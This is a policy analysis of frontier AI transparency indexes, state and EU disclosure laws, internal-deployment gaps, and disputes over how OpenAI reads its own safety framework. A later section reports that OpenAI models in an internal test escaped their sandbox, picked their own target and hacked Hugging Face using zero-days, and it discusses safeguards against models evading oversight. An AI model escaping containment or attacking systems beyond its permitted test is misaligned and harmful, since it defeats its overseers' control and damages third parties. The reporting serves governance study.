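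Asking companies about their disclosures helps explain the gaps and sometimes fills them. When the Transparency Index first requested reports, in 2024, several companies explained that they did not use human labour to create training data. They had earlier said nothing about pay and working conditions because they had nothing to report. In 2025 the researchers sent every company its provisional scores, and the replies raised the average score by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Some of the increase came from corrections and some from companies publishing more.

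Questionnaires favour the companies that answer them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The companies that submitted reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't, perhaps because they were more open or because their own staff knew where to find the evidence.

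The Future of Life Institute sent out 35 questions and got answers from five of the nine companies it assessed. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell to an F. Responding is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond loses credit for that failure and for anything its answers might have revealed. Readers can't tell from the grade alone how much of xAI's fall reflects its conduct.

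Scorers sometimes infer what they can't observe. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a weak substitute because a company can carefully test whether its model can hack other people's computers and still protect the model's weights poorly.

As a partial remedy, the Transparency Index now gives a company the point if it states that it lacks a piece of information, such as the energy its cloud provider used, and names who holds it. A disclosure law could extend this by requiring one of four answers to each item: yes, no, not applicable, or withheld. Readers would still not learn what a company had withheld, but they could distinguish it from something the company had never done.

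### Do the indexes agree?

Three of the comparisons cover the same five American developers, so their rankings can be set side by side.

| | Written frameworks: Stelling and colleagues | Transparency: Wan and colleagues | Overall safety practice: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
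| Meta | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

All three rankings put Anthropic first and xAI last, and differ only on the companies in between. On a standard measure of rank agreement, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the institute's ranking scores 0.9 against each of the other two, which score 0.7 against each other. With only five companies, these scores are modest evidence of agreement, because two random orderings would score 0.9 or higher about once in 24 tries.

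The rankings are not independent either. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its frameworks area, and all the scorers draw on many of the same public documents. The scorers also worked at different times. SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, while the institute collected evidence until June.

When scorers rank companies differently, they have usually measured different things. SaferAI scored Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's because Meta's described threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly and relied less on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI once counted such documents too, but stopped partly because model cards vary in depth, even between models from one company, which made consistent scoring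 difficult.

DeepSeek's position differs more between the two indexes. It scored 32 on the Transparency Index, one point above Meta, but received a failing grade on the institute's index, where Meta finished four places higher. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and has disclosed a fair amount about them, but it has not published a safety framework. The Transparency Index has only ten indicators specifically about a model's risks and the measures taken against them, compared with 34 about the data, computing power and other resources used to build it, so a hospital choosing a model for its safety would learn little from the total score.

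### What "high" means for biological weapons

A score can hide differences in what companies mean by the same word. The definitions that METR collected in December 2025 show this for biological weapons. OpenAI and Microsoft both had a level called "High", while Anthropic's nearest equivalent was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Stated point of comparison |
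|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | None in the definition |
| Microsoft: High | An expert with a PhD, or a "medium-skilled actor" with a scientific education | "develop and deliver" a novel threat (the expert) or a known one (the medium-skilled actor) | None in the definition |

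The three definitions overlap. OpenAI's "novice" and Microsoft's "medium-skilled actor" could be the same biology graduate. But a model that helped that graduate make a known pathogen, and gave no help with releasing it, would meet OpenAI's definition of High and might not meet Anthropic's or Microsoft's definitions, which also mention using the weapon.

Now suppose another model was useless to beginners but gave experts meaningful help to develop and deliver a new kind of weapon. Microsoft would rate it High. OpenAI would not, because its High level concerns novices. The model would reach OpenAI's higher Critical level only if it enabled an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat. Anthropic's level above CBRN-3 concerned help to state weapons programmes. No company's definition is stricter in both cases, so a reader can't convert one scale into another by moving every rating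 up or down a level.

The measured risk of a model also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps an attacker beyond the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots, so it counts help that a rival's model already provides. If a company instead compared its model with the tools available at its release, each new model would seem to add less, even as the total help available to an attacker grew. Google DeepMind also uses a baseline without generative AI, but it defines its threshold by the additional harm expected "at severe scale" rather than by what a person of a given skill could make.

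All these definitions also rest on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Precise cut-offs would help, but Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve frameworks a score of 10% or less for stating thresholds as numbers. If OpenAI and Microsoft each reported that a new model was below High, a reader would still not know which model would help an attacker more.

### Poor disclosure or poor practice?

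A low score may mean that a company takes few precautions or that it publishes little about them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling which, because companies control most of the evidence.

Its grades for current harms rely partly on safety tests that outsiders run on the models, so a company needs to disclose less to do well there. Its grades for risk assessment depend much more on what a company reveals about its own testing. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both failed on risk assessment but received a C- on current harms. Meta did better on risk assessment, with a D+, than on current harms, with a D-. This suggests that the two Chinese companies' low marks partly reflect how little they publish, and that Meta's openness about testing does not mean its models behave better. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model that refuses everyday harmful requests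 might still be useful to a skilled attacker.

High scores can also be misleading. SaferAI checked whether a framework contained a commitment, but could not check whether the commitment was any good. A company could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises about dangerous models because they don't expect to build one soon.

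Companies don't always do what they have written, either. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Better documents would not solve that problem, because a company could fill in the same form as another, in the same terms, and still be wrong about its model.

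## Which models and activities do the laws cover?

A company has to decide whether the law requires it to write any of these documents. It must judge whether its model is large enough to be covered, whether letting a partner try the model amounts to a release, whether its own staff use the model "extensively", and whether a month of changes has produced a different model. The answers depend on the terms that trigger each requirement, and the statutes leave several of them undefined. If two developers interpret the same term differently, one may report on an activity that the other never mentions, and readers will see no sign that their interpretations differ.

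### Counting the computing behind a model

The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words. AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model.

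A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run in which it intends to use that much computing power, so the law can apply to it before the model exists. The company must itself use that much computing power or intend to, so a business that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it using little computing power apparently does not become a frontier developer in California.

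Developers calculate how much computing went into training their own models, and the statutes give few instructions for doing so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), lists some of the choices they face. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and may or may not count the computing that this takes. They face the same choice about work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and about training methods that turn out to add nothing to the model's abilities. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the legal threshold, and a company that wanted to stay below it could choose to count less of the computing.

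A narrow count matters most for small models trained on the answers of larger ones, a common method called distillation. The small model is arguably not a modification of the larger one, and if the company leaves out the computing that produced the answers, its total may fall well below 10^26. Small models can still be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini, which they thought unlikely to pass the threshold, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release.

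Outsiders have trouble telling whether even the best-known models cross a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in July 2025 that commentators disagreed about whether o1 would have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a model's initial training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it processes. A Microsoft research paper, perhaps inadvertently, put o1-preview at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at about 100 billion. At those sizes, they would have needed about 56 trillion and 167 trillion tokens, respectively, to reach 10^26. Outsiders did not know how many tokens either model was trained on, and the rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which these models relied on heavily.

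Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025. If they were right, the laws' coverage is now uncertain mainly for smaller models. California's yearly review of its definitions must consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that they are met.

### Letting others use a model

A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model. In all three states, deploying means making the model "available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software. Giving access mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill (Illinois General Assembly) also excludes access mainly for research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted Illinois definitions as closely tracking those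 of the other two states.

The exclusion for evaluation makes sense, because a company would otherwise have to publish its report before giving the model to the outside testers whose findings belong in it. But the developer decides what the "primary purpose" of the access is. For example, it might let 200 business customers use an unreleased model in their ordinary work for four months and ask for their comments. A cautious company would call this deployment and publish a report at the start, but another could call it evaluation and publish nothing until the general launch.

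The statutes do not define "third party" either. They do define "affiliate", as a company under common control, but use the term only to add up revenue. A developer that belongs to a large group could treat its sister companies as part of itself, and let tens of thousands of their employees use a model without counting that as deployment. A court might not accept that reading, but nothing in the definition rules it out.

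### Using a model "extensively internally"

The word "deploy" does not cover a developer's in-house use of its own model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how SB 53, the RAISE Act, EU law and a federal bill treat this use. They explain that companies often run internal versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let these versions read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. An in-house model can therefore pose different risks from the public version, even when both share the same underlying model.

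Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules. It is often unclear which internal uses the rules cover. The rules rely on assessments at set points, although internal models can change continuously. Regulators also cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what those models can do.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are clearer about coverage than the other two regimes because both mention internal use. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of that use and describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". But Kwon and Casper found that neither statute defines "extensive" use. Whether use is extensive could depend on how long or often employees use the model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output.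 The Illinois bill uses the same phrase without defining it.

A company might have a model that only 12 researchers use, but that runs as 5,000 copies around the clock, writing and testing code. The company could describe this use as limited if it counted users, or extensive if it counted computing. Neither statute expressly requires the company to disclose which measure it chose.

The word "extensively" applies only to the review before the decision, so a narrow reading of it does not remove a company's other duties. The company must still describe how it manages internal risk, whatever its level of use, and its internal-use summary must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. But if its framework calls for an assessment only when use becomes extensive, a company that never meets its own definition may have nothing to summarise.

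Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of replacement. Lawmakers could base the duty on what a model does, such as performing work the company relies on, reaching sensitive infrastructure or running with reduced safeguards. Or they could base it on whether the total computing a company uses to run the model exceeds a set limit. A computing limit would be harder to game but might not track risk closely. Tests of what the model does would track risk better, but regulators would depend on the company's own account of it.

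New York's law, in the text from the New York State Senate, also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It does not cover a model that a developer builds and uses entirely in California, unless the model is later developed, deployed or operated in New York.

### When a changed model needs a new report

Developers must publish a transparency report for a "new" or "substantially modified" model, but the state laws define neither term. Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has been modified enough to need a new report, so each company sets its own definition. Readers can compare the criteria that these companies publish. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish any criteria.

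The similar phrase "material modification" refers only to changes to the framework, which the company must publish within 30 days. Substantially changing a model does not start this deadline if the framework stays the same.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any general definition of a new model would work well. Requiring a full report after every small adjustment to a model's weights would be excessive, but a test that ignores small adjustments could miss changes that matter. A developer can also make a model more capable without retraining it, by giving it new tools or more time to work on each answer. Under the state laws, the company could then argue that it has not modified the model. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better because, as Kwon and Casper report, it lists access to additional tools and an increase in the computing used to run a model as reasons to update a model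 report.

The EU also treats a developer's own changes differently from an outsider's. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, later fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. An outside company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. The outside company's duties cover only its modification. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission also supplies substitute thresholds because the company may not know how much computing the original training used.

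The original developer could therefore retrain its model at great expense without the result counting as a new model. That need not leave a gap, because the Code requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle. They must update the report when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has "materially undermined" their earlier case for the model's safety, though the signatory decides when it has such grounds.

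### Does EU law cover internal models?

The AI Act distinguishes a model, the trained network, from a system, which adds the software that lets people or other programs use the model. According to AGORA's copy of Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing them on the market.

In the definitions set out by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, "placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use". Only the second definition mentions a company's own use, and the Act does not apply it to models, so a developer could argue that it has no duties for a model it keeps to itself.

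Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues against this view, while accepting that the question remains open. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds four ways in which the Act could cover an internal system:

- The developer puts the system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU.
- It places the system on the market by making it available there for business use, including in its own business.
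- It is based in the EU, or has staff there, and uses the system as a "deployer".
- It runs the system abroad, but people in the EU use the output. An office in Paris might receive research produced by a system in California, for example.

Covering the underlying model requires another step in the argument. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats a provider as having placed its own model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research responds to the exemption argument by saying that frontier developers rarely use a bare model for internal work, and that connecting it to tools and giving it permissions makes it part of a system.

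The same recital also partly supports the other side, because it exempts a company's own model from the model duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the class of very capable models to which the 10^25 threshold applies, should always be subject to their duties. Recitals guide courts but cannot create duties on their own, so the wording of Article 2 could still matter in a dispute.

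Developers might also rely on two research exemptions. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. Apollo Research reads this as covering only the time before any release, including an internal one, so the exemption would end once employees use the system for real work. It is still unclear which preparatory activities qualify.

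Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow. The Act does not define scientific research but contrasts it with research aimed at products, and EU chemicals law associates the term with controlled, laboratory-scale work. A model built purely to study how neural networks function could qualify. A model that helps design the company's next commercial model should not, so most AI research automation would be covered by the Act. The Commission could read the exemption more broadly to include very large scientific projects.

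Kwon and Casper agree with Apollo Research on all this, but their agreement adds little independent support because they rely largely on the same legal analysis. Even if that analysis is right, a developer that keeps its staff, its model and all the output outside the EU would probably not be covered. The American state laws have no comparable research exemption for companies, although New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

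### What regulators can find out

A regulator can require documents only from companies it knows the law covers. Users and journalists soon notice a public model, but an internal one may leave no evidence outside the company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to show that a developer falls under the law, but cannot demand that information until they have shown that the developer is covered.

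The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let officials request code, training data and model weights from any covered developer. But the bill prohibits developers only from deploying a model without complying, and it defines "deploy" as releasing a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for years, in breach of its duty to take part in the bill's programme, without officials knowing to request information from it.

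New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Each state's regulator will publish a register of the companies that have filed. California has no such register. The registers do not list the models that companies run internally, and the internal-use summaries need not include the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper found no independent way for the states to verify what the summaries contain.

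Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see even less of an internal model. The Code requires detailed model reports when a company places a model on the market, so for models a company never sells, they think officials would mostly receive its general framework. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe a full report for that model too.

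### A model that changes every day

In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a model in January. In February it fine-tunes the model every day, adds tools and changes how employees use it. By March the model may have very different capabilities, but the developer has called each change immaterial.

Small daily gains from training can add up. For example, if a model succeeded in 20% of simulated cyberattacks in January, and each day's training raised that rate by 1% of its previous value, the rate after 90 days would be 20% × 1.01^90, or about 49%.

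Suppose the company's framework defines a substantial modification as one that improves this score by more than a tenth. If the company compares each version with the previous day's, no change ever qualifies. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the model crosses the threshold every ten days, which means nine reports in three months. The statutes don't specify which baseline to use.

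The table shows what each law would require if the company operated in every jurisdiction and the three months began in January 2028, when all the duties are in force.

| | Only the company's staff use the model | Customers receive each day's version |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing when the model changes; a confidential summary of any internal-use assessment every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | A new transparency report with any version that the company considers substantially modified |
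| New York | Same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | Same |
| Illinois | Same as New York; a yearly audit of whether the company followed its framework | Same, with machine-readable summaries; the same audit |
| EU, for a signatory of the Code | If the Act covers the model, continuing assessment, and an updated report when the company has reason to think a change has materially undermined its safety case | The same assessment and updates |

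For the in-house model, the state laws are weaker than Kwon and Casper suggest. They attribute the lack of disclosure to the company's power to decide which changes are material, and therefore when a transparency report is due. But a company owes that report only when it deploys a model to a third party. While the model stayed in-house, the developer would not have to publish anything, even if it admitted that the model had changed completely. Its next summary to the state might also describe the January assessment, if the developer had not made a new one.

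Daily fine-tuning can affect whether the law covers a model. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is just below the state threshold of 10^26. If each day's fine-tuning adds 2 × 10^22 operations, the total passes the threshold on day 51. The company might argue that immaterial fine-tuning adds nothing to the total, because the statute counts fine-tuning "or other material modifications". On that reading, calling each step immaterial would keep the model outside the law as well as out of the reports.

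The European test suits this example best because it concerns whether the safety case still holds, so small changes should count together. But it still depends on the developer checking the model, and a company that does not test it again until April may have no grounds to believe that anything important has changed.

### Covering models or covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these questions by covering companies rather than models. Their sample definition applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had tested for them. The company's next report would then cover the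 model in the example, whether or not anyone considered it new.

They argue that the amount of computing used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models through reinforcement learning and by using more computing on each answer. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, each far below the threshold. Some risks do not come from any one model. For example, a company may fail to protect a secret training method, or may hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

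Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They approve medicines individually because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A frontier model that its developer keeps changing is more like a bank's product than a drug.

A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. Deciding which salaries and computers count as spending on general-purpose AI research would still take judgement, especially in a large technology group. But financial auditors already check what companies spend, and they have no comparable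 routine for checking how much computing power companies use for training.

The case for covering models is strongest if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based law could then miss serious risks from smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer to this. A fixed computing threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. They consider this a fault because it spreads officials' attention over models behind the frontier, but it would be an advantage if those models were dangerous. The threshold would still miss a model that became dangerous while staying below it. Reports on individual models are also more useful to a customer who wants to know about one product.

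A spending test would not remove the need for trigger terms either. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that, between regular reports, companies might disclose any major decision likely to bring a "substantial capability gain". A developer could interpret that phrase as freely as "substantially modified". The regular reports would be more useful for comparing companies, because they would have fixed dates and a company could not postpone them by deciding that nothing important had happened.

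The state laws already combine the two approaches. They use computing to select the models and revenue to select the companies with the most duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a mixed design a sensible intermediate step. New York first defined large developers by their computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state's later switch to California's revenue test narrowed the group.

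Revenue, however, doesn't measure how much research a company does. An independent developer could spend $2 billion a year on training and earn almost nothing because it kept its models for its own research. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries. It also wouldn't have to produce a transparency report as long as it deployed nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but in California and New York it would face no civil penalty under these laws for not reporting them. A $1 billion spending test would cover it from the start.

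## What happens when a company's own wording decides whether a safeguard is due?

Companies' frameworks contain trigger terms too. A developer that promises extra protection once a model reaches a certain level must decide what that level means and whether the model has reached it. Because SB 53 makes frameworks binding, the answers can also determine whether the company has broken the law. Outsiders challenged OpenAI's reading of its own framework twice in 2026, both times over the meaning of a few words.

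### A safeguard for "High" capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

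A High rating in cybersecurity brings several requirements. The disputed one calls for safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", in case the model works against the company's intentions while employees are using it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

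The framework lists each risk beside the safeguards for it. The safeguard's entry has one condition, large-scale internal deployment. The risk's entry has another, because it describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. The critics applied only the condition in the safeguard's entry, so they considered the safeguard due for any model with a High rating and wide internal use. OpenAI also applied the condition in the risk's entry, so it considered the safeguard unnecessary for a model without long-range autonomy.

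OpenAI explained this in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promising to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

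OpenAI's framework says it should set out its protections in a Safeguards Report, where it may claim that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. A safeguard against a risk does have little purpose if the risk cannot arise, which gives OpenAI's reading some logic. But the framework's inclusion of this claim suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report rather than treat it as a reason to skip the report.

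OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for such a report. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had probably fallen short.

OpenAI's reading depended on showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for that. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing computer commands. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

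Other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But Irregular, a security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, even though it had no definitive evidence. For long-range autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguard. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would have struggled to rule out autonomy with proxy tests alone. Two companies with identical thresholds could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they used different burdens of proof, so a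 reader needs to know which one each company uses.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and senior management makes the final decision. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

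### A halt for "Critical" capability

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Critics asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards meeting a Critical standard.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

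Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the breach met this description. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading supported that view but saw room for dispute. The models had used zero-days, but perhaps not of every severity, and the threshold might require, for example, a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

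That doubt affects only the first route. The second does not mention severity, but it depends on whether the strategy was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target. It is also unclear how the phrase about a high-level goal applies to models that chose their own target while trying to pass a test. These terms leave a company considerable room to argue that almost any single attack does not qualify.

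OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, and said it was conducting a review. It published the results on 26 August. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes work with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but does not say whether the main model involved was Critical. Six days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called a different model, Astra, the first it was designating Critical, so it had not given the July model that label. By then OpenAI had deactivated the July model, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a decision on whether it was Critical would have made little difference to its development, but would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets the threshold.

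Astra also raised the question of when the promise to halt takes effect. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. Some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

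The framework's wording supports either of two dates for the start of the duty to halt. If being unable to rule out a level counts as reaching it, as OpenAI had decided for High in February, the duty began on 7 August unless the company had already specified its Critical safeguards. If only a firm finding counts, the duty began when OpenAI considered the safeguards ready, and there was nothing left to halt.

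The July breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards were due even on OpenAI's reading. But the clause applies to internal "deployment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, distinguishes research, which includes testing, from internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work. Under that distinction, a test might fall outside the clause however autonomous the model was.

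### What followed

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the existing thresholds. The company changed its practices faster than the framework's text, and by November it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage.

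State officials responded mainly through laws other than SB 53. On 4 August, several state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. His list did not include SB 53. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, from its 2025 restructuring, that includes security commitments.

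According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53's incident rules did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation. OpenAI's own promises were therefore the more obvious basis for a case under SB 53, provided they were in the document the law covers.

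### Which document binds OpenAI?

In press reports, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in February but called the framework voluntary in July. Between the two articles, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company identifies there as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) announced this document on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

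The July description is therefore better for the period since May. It is less clear which framework applied in February. SB 53 already required OpenAI to have one, but the new document does not identify its predecessor. OpenAI answered the Midas Project by interpreting the Preparedness Framework, apparently without denying that the law applied to it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Preparedness Framework was the one the law required at the time.

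| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | Framework under SB 53; public summary under the EU Code |
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Highest cybersecurity level | Critical | Tier 3, defined in almost the same words |
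| Consequence of reaching it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards to a Critical standard | "Appropriate" mitigations; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale deployment of models rated High in cybersecurity | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |

The legal document keeps the thresholds but omits both disputed commitments. If the same arguments arose under it, critics would have to show that OpenAI's mitigations were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that development continued. But the legal document covers much smaller disasters, so neither document is stricter in every respect.

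The older Preparedness Framework may still have some legal force. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the legal document, and that document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. But OpenAI could fail to keep a voluntary promise without having lied about it.

### Anthropic's two documents

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary. The policy would reflect what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

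Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The voluntary policy used to contain Anthropic's best-known promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. The law protects the practice of publishing a framework, but it did not protect Anthropic's promise to pause, because Anthropic had kept that promise out of its legal document. Anthropic dropped the promise openly. It published the new version of its policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original, publicly explained the reasons.

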